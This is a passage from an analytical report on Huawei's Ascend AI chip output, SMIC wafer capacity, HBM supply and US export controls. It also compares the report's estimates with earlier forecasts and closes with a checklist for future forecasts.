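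The 910C scores higher than its successor only because Epoch compares the two at different precisions. If the 910C ran 8-bit work at its 16-bit speed, it would count as 0.39 of an H100, and Huawei's total would fall to about 710,000 H100-equivalents. The 910Cs can use leftover TSMC dies, so only the 950s, worth 540,000 H100-equivalents, definitely need new logic wafers.

One H100-equivalent takes about two 950s, or four good compute dies. If 80% of packages work, an SMIC wafer with 50 good dies supplies about 10 H100-equivalents, and one with 18 good dies supplies about 3.6.

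### What the unit leaves out

The 950PR and 950DT have the same H100-equivalent rating, although the 950DT reads its memory two and a half times as fast. Huawei does better when chips are compared by memory bandwidth. Its 2026 mix has about as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s, at 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) each, or nearly 6% of what Epoch's figures imply for Nvidia. Price also narrows the gap. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch assumes, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much computing per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar. This comparison depends on a guess, because no authoritative price for the 950DT exists.

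Huawei's programming platform, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so Ascend chips probably achieve a smaller share of their rated speed than Nvidia's do. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Software can matter more than a whole chip generation. In one SemiAnalysis test that Epoch cites, the same Nvidia hardware produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens a second per chip, depending on the program that served the model.

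CANN is improving. In September 2026 Wang Tao, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that developers had trained more than 40 models natively on Ascend and that outsiders now made up 61% of CANN's developers, according to DoNews's *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (2026). That count doesn't show how large the models were or how efficiently developers trained them.

Ascends also use more electricity than Nvidia's chips for the same computing power. The 384-chip system has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack but draws 4.1 times the power. Patel and colleagues don't consider this a limit in China, which since 2011 has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. A single site can still run short of power, and Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, gave power delivery on one campus as a reason for building clusters of roughly 200,000 chips.

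### Scenarios for 2028 and 2030

Epoch's longer projections start with a strict case in which Huawei uses only HBM made in China. This leaves out the foreign stockpile, smuggled memory and the 950PR, which has no HBM. Huawei's 2026 output then falls to 240,000 chips, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents. By 2028 it reaches almost 1 million, while Nvidia approaches 100 million.

The other two cases are deliberately generous:

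- **Smuggling:** Huawei obtains ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 as it gets from domestic suppliers. At $15 a gigabyte this would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch calls it implausible.
- **Memory expansion:** China reaches 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM. Some estimates of China's total DRAM capacity for that date are only 1.4 million. Huawei makes just one chip, the Ascend 980, for which Epoch has to guess both the speed and the 384 GB of memory.

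The last two columns of the table show how many SMIC wafers each case would need if later Ascend chips provided as much computing power per square millimetre of logic as the 950. The 2030 row also includes an assumed 20% gain from the denser N+4 process.

| Case | Huawei's output, H100-equivalents a year | Compared with Nvidia | Wafers a year at 50 good dies each | Wafers a year at 18 good dies each |
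|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, domestic HBM only | About 1 million | 1% | 99,000 | 275,000 |
| 2028, ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11 million | 11% | 1.1 million | 3.0 million |
| 2030, optimistic memory expansion | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output | 1.0–1.5 million | 2.7–4.1 million |

Suppose SMIC runs 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2028, the level SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2027. If Huawei keeps a 43% share and still makes 30 million phone processors, it would have about 300,000 wafers left for Ascend that year. That covers the domestic case even at poor yields, so extra wafers would add no HBM accelerators. The extra wafers could instead be used for chips with LPDDR, which count equally in H100-equivalents but are less useful for generating text.

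In the smuggling case, SMIC's output becomes the limit, so every extra wafer or improvement in yield would add computing power. Huawei's 300,000 wafers would support about 3 million H100-equivalents at 50 good dies per wafer, but only 1.1 million at 18. With poor yields, $40 billion of memory would add almost no computing power.

In the 2030 case, Ascend chips alone would need 83,000 to 124,000 wafers a month at the higher yield and 230,000 to 340,000 at the lower one. China's reported goal of adding 500,000 wafers a month by 2030 would be enough at either yield, but the capacity SemiAnalysis forecasts for SMIC in 2027 would be too low at both. The 2030 case therefore depends on optimistic forecasts for both memory supply and SMIC's capacity.

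### When chip performance matters more than memory

Epoch divides the gap between the two companies in the domestic case into memory and the computing that each company pairs with it:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so the gap in total computing power is almost 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times because CXMT and XMC make more HBM at better yields. But Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to about 9 times, so the gap in total computing power is still about 100 times. The gap in memory bandwidth falls from 71 times to 32 times.

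Much of that growing advantage depends on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, whose design isn't settled. Epoch assumes that it will have 256 GB of memory, but reports range from 192 GB to 1 TB. With 256 GB, the chip would have about 11 times as much four-bit computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's Ascend 960DT. With 1 TB, the ratio would be less than 3, and Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many Rubin Ultras from the same amount of memory. The memory gap should narrow in either case, but it's less certain that the performance gap will grow as much as Epoch expects.

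SMIC's wafers could help Huawei close the gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM. If Huawei put twice as much logic beside each stack, it could make 2 million H100-equivalents in 2028 from domestic memory instead of 1 million. This would take about 200,000 wafers at 50 good dies per wafer, or 550,000 at 18, so Huawei's 300,000 wafers would be enough only at the higher yield. Moving to N+4 would help less, reducing Nvidia's advantage from ninefold to about 7.5-fold. Neither change would speed up the memory, so training and prompt processing would gain more than text generation.

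### Huawei's revised roadmap

Huawei published a three-year Ascend roadmap in September 2025 and brought part of it forward a year later. The table compares the original and revised schedules, using dates from 华尔街见闻's *华为全联接大会* (2026), DoNews and Epoch. The 960DT's memory figure comes from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The ratings from the 960 onwards depend on Huawei delivering the doubling it promises with each generation.

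| Chip | Earlier date | Date as of late 2026 | H100-equivalents | Memory and bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | Large-scale supply from end-2026 or early 2027 | 0.5 | Up to 144 GB, 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 1 | 288 GB, 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 1 | Not published |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 2 | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | None | 2029 | 4 | Not published |
| 990 | None | 2030 | Not published | Not published |

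The new dates make one of Epoch's comparisons too pessimistic. Epoch expected Nvidia's lead in four-bit performance to reach 17.5 times in 2027, based on comparing the new Rubin chip with the Ascend 950. If Huawei has the 960DT on sale by then, the lead would be just under 9 times. But Wang promised only that the chip would be "ready" in the first quarter, and large-scale supply of the 950DT may start at about the same time.

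Releasing the 960DT earlier would not raise the total computing power of Huawei's chips while memory is scarce. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT but uses three times as much HBM as the 950DT's 96 GB version. The domestic HBM that Epoch allots to 240,000 950DTs would be enough for only 80,000 960DTs, reducing total computing power from about 120,000 H100-equivalents to 80,000.

SMIC's process also seems unlikely to provide the doubling. Epoch believes both the 950 and the 960 use N+3, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. The 960 would then need about twice as much good silicon from SMIC as the 950, and its larger package would have more parts that can fail.

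### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips through a network in which any chip can reach any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same for 384 chips, at less than half the speed per chip. It has 3.6 times as much memory as Nvidia's rack and 2.1 times the bandwidth, which lets Huawei run a large model across one fast network. Patel and colleagues considered this part of Huawei's technology a generation ahead of Nvidia's.

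Connecting every pair of chips at full speed becomes impractical when a system has thousands of them. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for up to 8,192 chips, joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a system. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network, but data for a distant chip must pass through shared links that may be congested.

This arrangement suits mixture-of-experts models well. These models consist of many small networks and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the networks over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute, and the messages between chips are small. Workloads that move large amounts of data between distant chips would benefit much less. Huawei hasn't published the bandwidth between the two halves of a SuperPoD, which would show how well the system handles such workloads.

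In a published simulation, Huawei's laboratory found that a cluster of 100,000 chips built from 4,096-chip systems would use 2.75 times as much of its theoretical performance as one built from eight-chip servers. According to Wang, communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a conventional cluster. If it took exactly 40%, removing it completely would make training only 1.67 times as fast. Either the simulated cluster of eight-chip servers loses far more than 40% of its time to communication, or the larger systems also save time in other ways.

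Huawei has since shrunk its next system, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, which was to have 15,488 chips and 30 exaflops of 8-bit performance, according to Converge Digest. The version announced in September 2026 has 4,096 chips and 8 exaflops. Performance per chip is about the same in both plans, so Huawei doesn't seem to have lowered its per-chip target. Experts cited in 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) attribute the cut to shortages of manufacturing capacity and HBM. That is plausible but not proven. Huawei also plans to connect these systems into clusters of up to a million chips, and smaller units may be easier to build and keep running.

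TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of the 910C systems were in use by September 2026. At 384 chips each, they contain about 384,000 910Cs, or 300,000 H100-equivalents. 华尔街见闻 says the 1,000 systems use the Ascend 950 instead. The 910C is more plausible, because even at 1,024 chips each, the size of the machine Huawei exhibited in July, 1,000 Ascend 950 systems would need about as many 950s as Epoch expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

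### LogicFolding

Huawei uses a stacking method called LogicFolding in its Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip. It plans three more generations of phone chips before releasing its first AI chip to use the method, the Ascend 990, in 2030.

Besides increasing density, the method saves time and power because signals can travel a short distance between layers instead of along a long wire across the die. Huawei also hopes to put memory directly above or below the logic. In today's packages, data enters a die through its edges, so doubling a die's width and height quadruples its computing area but only doubles the room for memory connections. If the connections were spread across the whole face of the die, the room for them would grow as fast as the computing area.

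Huawei reports that the first folded Kirin has 54% more transistors per square millimetre. It measured a 41% power saving at a reduced clock speed and voltage, and a 13% speed gain at full voltage, so the chip can't deliver both at once.

AI chips will be much harder to fold than phone processors. A phone processor produces perhaps 10 watts of heat, while an Ascend produces hundreds, and folding would trap some of it between layers. Folding would also lower yield. At the defect density assumed earlier, if Huawei bonded untested dies in pairs, less than 2% of the stacks would work with 800 mm² dies and about 12% with 400 mm² dies. Huawei could avoid most of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones. Epoch lists the machines for bonding and inspecting the dies as free of export controls, but the controls cover some of the tools that make vertical connections through the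 silicon.

LogicFolding adds no transistors per wafer, so any gain in computing power per wafer would have to come from faster clocks or better use of the logic. It could make Huawei's Ascend chips more competitive after 2030, but Huawei would need more wafers to make the same number of chips. By then Nvidia should have been selling stacked chips for two years, made using a process with far denser transistors.

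### Output from other designers

Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI computing production. On that basis, Chinese designers together will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including 220,000 from companies other than Huawei.

Cambricon's planned output alone would exceed that remainder. If it made the 500,000 accelerators it reportedly plans, and each matched an Ascend 950, they would add 250,000 H100-equivalents. But Cambricon may not get enough wafers or memory, and many of its chips are probably slower than the Ascend 950. TrendForce estimates that the Siyuan 590 is only 15–20% faster than the Siyuan 290, which Cambricon launched in 2021.

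Ma reports that MetaX said its C600 accelerator entered mass production in May 2026 on an entirely domestic process. Its successor, the C700, is still in design. The C600 shows that a smaller designer can get chips made in China, but MetaX gave no production figures.

### How much computing China wants

Huawei says it cannot meet Chinese demand. Eric Xu, another of its rotating chairmen, told journalists in September 2026 that sales depended on how many chips the supply chain could produce, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). Huawei has an interest in describing its products as scarce, but it is also holding back from a full expansion abroad, which it would be less likely to do if it had unsold chips.

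Training plans give one rough estimate of demand. At the same event, Liao expected six or seven Chinese labs to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, and said this required systems like the 256,000-chip cluster Huawei was testing. If each lab wanted one such cluster of 950DTs, the labs would need a total of 1.5 to 1.8 million chips, or 780,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents. A single cluster would take 80% of the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

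Running models may take more computing than training them. Wang put China's use at about 500 trillion tokens a day, or 5.8 billion a second. If the average token needs 80 billion operations and chips achieve 20% of their rated speed, China would need about 1.2 million H100s running constantly, and more at busy times. At 10% of rated speed, it would need twice as many. Reusing earlier results would lower the number.

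Wang also forecast a million trillion tokens a day by 2030, or 2,000 times as many. Under the same assumptions, producing them would take more than 2 billion H100s. Either each token will take far less computing power to produce or the forecast is much too high, so the forecast can't be used to estimate future chip demand.

Chinese demand for rented computing abroad appears larger still. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that new US limits on such rentals could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At $40,000 and 3.9 H100-equivalents per chip, the lost revenue would represent 4.3 to 6 million H100-equivalents, four to five times China's estimated domestic production in 2026. The true number is probably lower because Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes networking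 equipment and some of the lost sales would be to non-Chinese customers in countries that now need licences.

These estimates measure different things and partly overlap, so they cannot be added together. But they all suggest that Chinese companies would buy considerably more computing power than domestic chipmakers can supply.

### Nvidia chips bought, smuggled and rented

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to export Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same rated throughput, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent.

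Few H200s have reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing has restricted imports. When the first deliveries arrived in August, the US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026, citing Reuters).

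That stockpile would equal 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what all Chinese designers will make this year. It is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 that quarter, the average price would have been only $4,000 a chip. At an illustrative $30,000 each, that revenue would account for 80,000 chips. Nvidia must have sold most of the stockpile earlier, or Reuters' sources may have overstated it.

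On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason. Chips already in Hong Kong could still enter the mainland if Beijing allowed it.

Smuggled chips are much harder to count. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow China to buy. But the labs may have trained their models in foreign data centres, so this doesn't prove that the chips are in China. Epoch's estimates include smuggled HBM, but that memory is already counted in Huawei's total and can't be used to estimate how many finished Nvidia chips cross the border.

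Renting had been the easiest way for Chinese companies to use chips they could not import. In guidance issued in May, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. The guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. A foreign company could also own the chips and rent them to a Chinese one.

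The November rule targets that arrangement. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around controls on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned facilities.

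The rule took effect on 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay for the data-centre requirement, which would then start in mid-February 2027. Its effect will depend on what counts as "significant" and on whether operators can hide who their customers are. If it works, Chinese companies could lose access to more computing power than SMIC's expansion can replace in a year.

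### Whether Nvidia's sales slow Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has argued for years that giving up the Chinese market harms the American technology industry. A related argument is that Nvidia's sales hold back its Chinese rivals. A lab that can buy H200s has less reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei loses the revenue and fault reports that would help it improve. Epoch says such feedback from leading labs strengthened CUDA, and thinks it could do the same for CANN if Chinese labs used CANN more.

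Beijing seems to find this argument convincing. It has kept out chips that Chinese companies want, even while those companies are short of computing power. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University quoted by Technopolis News, says the government would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

Nvidia can't take many sales from Huawei, which already sells all the AI chips it makes. If the supply of HBM and working dies from SMIC limits how many Ascends Huawei can finish, importing 600,000 H200s would leave Huawei's output almost unchanged in 2026 and raise the computing power China gains this year by about half. The smaller designers don't seem short of customers either, since several have raised their prices by 20% to 50%.

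The reply is stronger for 2026 and 2027, because every estimate of Chinese demand is close to or above domestic supply. The case for substitution depends on slower effects. SMIC and CXMT decide on new factories years ahead, and a steady supply of Nvidia chips could make those investments look riskier. State funding weakens this effect, since Beijing can pay for capacity that private investors would not fund.

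Nvidia's sales could do the most lasting harm to Huawei in software. The companies that received H200s are among the largest users of AI in China, and their engineers' work would improve CANN fastest. But 10,000 chips don't meet the needs of a company that size, and as long as the rest of its computing has to come from Ascends, it still has to make its software work on them.

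## Testing the estimate against earlier forecasts

Several forecasts of Chinese AI chip output for 2025 and 2026 are now old enough to check. Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so most of the figures available to check the forecasts against are also estimates.

### The US figure of 200,000

The best-known forecast for 2025 came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, at a House subcommittee hearing on 12 June 2025 (House of Representatives, *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget*, 2025). The commerce secretary had recently said that China could make 200,000 AI chips. A congressman asked whether that was the government's formal figure, and whether it meant Huawei's chips or all Chinese ones. According to Zafar, in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, Kessler replied that Huawei's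 capacity to produce Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000".

Kessler was therefore giving a ceiling on Huawei's production capacity, not a forecast of its sales. The figure excluded Cambricon and every other Chinese designer. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei could make "just 200,000", which makes the ceiling sound like an estimate. Kessler didn't specify in his answer whether a "chip" meant a die or a finished accelerator, or whether he counted accelerators containing TSMC dies.

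Later estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 are about four times the earlier figure of 200,000. SemiAnalysis expected 805,000 accelerators, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. The research firm IDC counts 812,000 cards shipped in China, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). SemiAnalysis made its forecast with almost four months of the year left, and Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis. IDC counts shipments, which can include chips from earlier stock. Even so, the three figures make 200,000 very hard to defend as a ceiling on Huawei's total output.

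Low figures were common at the time. An earlier Epoch AI article cited reports that Huawei had made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascends of all kinds for that year. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations still treated 800,000 for 2025 as a very aggressive assumption that was double the highest public estimates, although SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier.

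Kessler's figure could be right if he meant only accelerators with logic dies from SMIC. Making 200,000 910Cs takes 400,000 dies, or about 2,400 wafers a month at 14 good dies per wafer. That would be 12% of SMIC's advanced wafers in the low case of 20,000 a month, a believable share given that SMIC also had to supply Huawei's phones. The other accelerators could have used dies from TSMC. Even this reading conflicts with SemiAnalysis's forecast that SMIC would make about 2.5 million Ascend dies that year.

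Huawei's statements don't settle the question. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei had shipped at least 1,000 multi-chip systems to more than 370 customers by September 2026. Huawei didn't break down the shipments, and it could have built many of the systems in 2026.

By December 2025, US officials had gone from a very low estimate to a very high one, concluding that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000, and Epoch expects 430,000. Two million 910Cs would need 16 million HBM stacks, more than the 13 million China had obtained from abroad in total. The officials may have considered only logic chip production and not HBM supply, or someone may have confused dies with accelerators, since Epoch's estimate for all Ascends in 2026 implies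 about 3 million compute dies.

### A good memory forecast and a poor total

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. It concluded that without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch's later estimate for domestic HBM is almost the same, but its total is at least five times as high.

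| Memory | SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpile | Used up by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Excluded | 80,000 |
| LPDDR or similar | Dismissed as unsuitable | 750,000 |
| All Ascends | 250,000–300,000 | 1.5 million |

The agreement in the first row is partly a coincidence. SemiAnalysis counted 910Cs with 128 GB of memory, while Epoch counts 950DTs with 96 GB. The accelerators in Epoch's estimate therefore contain 28% to 40% less domestic HBM in total than those in SemiAnalysis's forecast. Epoch also uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers, so its estimate isn't an independent check on the forecast.

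About 60% of the difference in the totals comes from the 950PR, which needs no HBM. SemiAnalysis's objection to cheaper memory has some merit, because 950PRs make up half of the accelerators in Epoch's estimate but provide only 31% of the memory bandwidth. Excluding them, Epoch's estimate for 2026 is 750,000 Ascends, slightly fewer than in 2025. SemiAnalysis's prediction of a decline therefore roughly holds for accelerators with HBM, even with the stockpile and smuggling included.

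The stockpile accounts for another third of the difference, and SemiAnalysis may prove closer on this part. Epoch subtracts only the memory that Huawei used from late 2024 on. If the same 13 million stacks also supplied all the Ascends that SemiAnalysis counts for 2024, Huawei would have started 2026 with enough memory for about 57,000 working 910Cs. Epoch's figure is 280,000 before it adjusts for smuggling.

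SemiAnalysis underestimated how fast CXMT would expand. In 2025 it expected the company to reach 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030, but by June 2026 it expected 500,000 by the end of 2028. It also thought CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E in 2026. That forecast was about right for the technology, but CXMT's samples came too late to increase Huawei's output that year.

### Doubling, tripling and 5nm

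In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, according to TrendForce, that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026. No public count for late 2026 shows whether it did. Doubling from the low case of 20,000 wafers a month would have taken 78% of the capacity SMIC added in the first nine months of the year, and doubling from SemiAnalysis's 45,000 would have required more than SMIC added. SemiAnalysis forecast growth of only a third.

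The same newspaper reported that China aimed to triple its total output of AI processors in 2026. On Epoch's estimate, Huawei's output of accelerators grows to about 1.9 times its 2025 level, well short of tripling. The computing power of those accelerators grows by only 53%, from about 576,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 to Epoch's 880,000 in 2026. The 2025 figure is based on SemiAnalysis's mix of chips and counts a 910B as half a 910C.

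Other designers are unlikely to make up the difference. IDC counts about 1.65 million Chinese accelerator cards in 2025, so tripling that number would require almost 5 million in 2026. If Huawei supplied 1.5 million, the others would have to quadruple their output in a year when Chinese designers were short of memory. The Financial Times had expected the expansion to give Cambricon, MetaX and Biren larger shares of SMIC's capacity, but in mid-2026 fifteen designers were still competing for it.

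IDC's figures also cast doubt on Epoch's assumption that Huawei accounts for 80% of China's domestic AI computing. Huawei shipped only 49% of the Chinese cards, so its average card would need about four times the computing power of its rivals' average card to reach 80%. That is possible if the rivals sold many small inference cards. Otherwise, Epoch's assumption attributes too little computing power to the other designers.

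Reports in 2025 that SMIC was close to 5nm production probably referred to N+3. They were roughly right about the date, because N+3 reached phones late that year, but it is a 7nm-class process rather than a 5nm one. According to Epoch, N+3 is still SMIC's leading process in mass production, and its successor, N+4, will probably not appear in an Ascend chip until the 970 in 2028.

### Huawei's dates and Huawei's volumes

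Huawei has kept to the near-term chip dates in the roadmap that TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) summarised. It has not yet shown that it can deliver the largest systems it announced with those chips.

| Product | Date announced in 2025 | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | In mass production that quarter, according to Epoch AI |
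| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | Running in Shanghai from September and Shantou from November |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, 8,192 chips | Q4 2026 | Huawei exhibited a 1,024-chip version in July |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster, over 520,000 chips | Q4 2026 | Would need more 950DTs than Epoch expects for the whole year |
| Ascend 960 series | Q4 2027 | Huawei now promises the 960DT for Q1 2027 and the 960PR for Q3 |

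There is good evidence that the 950DT arrived on time. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that a cluster in Shantou, built to serve foreign customers from within China, began operating in mid-November. Huawei and China Telecom had already opened one in Shanghai in September. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers on 30 November, as scheduled, but doesn't specify whether the service runs on the PR or the DT.

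These clusters provide little evidence about volume. The Shanghai system has room for up to 1,024 accelerators. The Shantou project cost about $150 million, which would buy 7,500 950DTs at $20,000 each if none of the money went to buildings, networks or power. Together, the two would account for less than 3% of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch expects in 2026. Huawei could have delivered many more to other customers, but launching on schedule isn't evidence that it did.

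Huawei's plans for the chip are much larger than Epoch's estimate. The SuperCluster described by Converge Digest would use 1.6 times as many chips as Epoch estimates for the whole year. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports a single planned order that would take half of Epoch's estimate. Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, reports that Huawei promises to launch the 960DT nine months ahead of schedule. Huawei's record makes that launch date fairly credible, but doesn't indicate how many chips will follow.

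### A checklist for the next forecast

Four mistakes account for much of the confusion in these figures, and an analyst can check for each before using a new one.

1. **Counting dies as accelerators.** Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend *dies* for 2026. Epoch's 1.5 million *accelerators* seem to confirm the plan, but they contain 3 million compute dies, nearly twice as many. SemiAnalysis makes a similar slip when it expects Huawei to make "millions of chips" in 2025 and then forecasts 805,000 accelerators. Convert every figure to good dies before comparing it with another.
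2. **Crediting SMIC with TSMC's dies.** Growth in Huawei's shipments from 2025 to 2026 can't measure SMIC's growth, because an unknown share of the 2025 accelerators had TSMC logic. Use sales of the Ascend 950 instead.
3. **Treating targets as output.** Half of Epoch's total for 2026 comes from Huawei's reported plan to ship 750,000 950PRs. If Huawei ships only 500,000, the total falls to 1.25 million without any change in the supply of HBM. Record whether each figure is a target, a capacity or a count, and replace targets when shipment data appear.
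4. **Assuming that designs stay fixed when an input runs short.** SemiAnalysis divided the available HBM by the needs of the 910C, but Huawei also built an accelerator that needed none. Huawei's current roadmap shows no plan to use LPDDR-like memory in later Ascends, though Epoch notes that a severe shortage could change that. A forecast for 2027 should therefore include a case in which Huawei again sells a version without HBM, and count its computing power and memory bandwidth separately.
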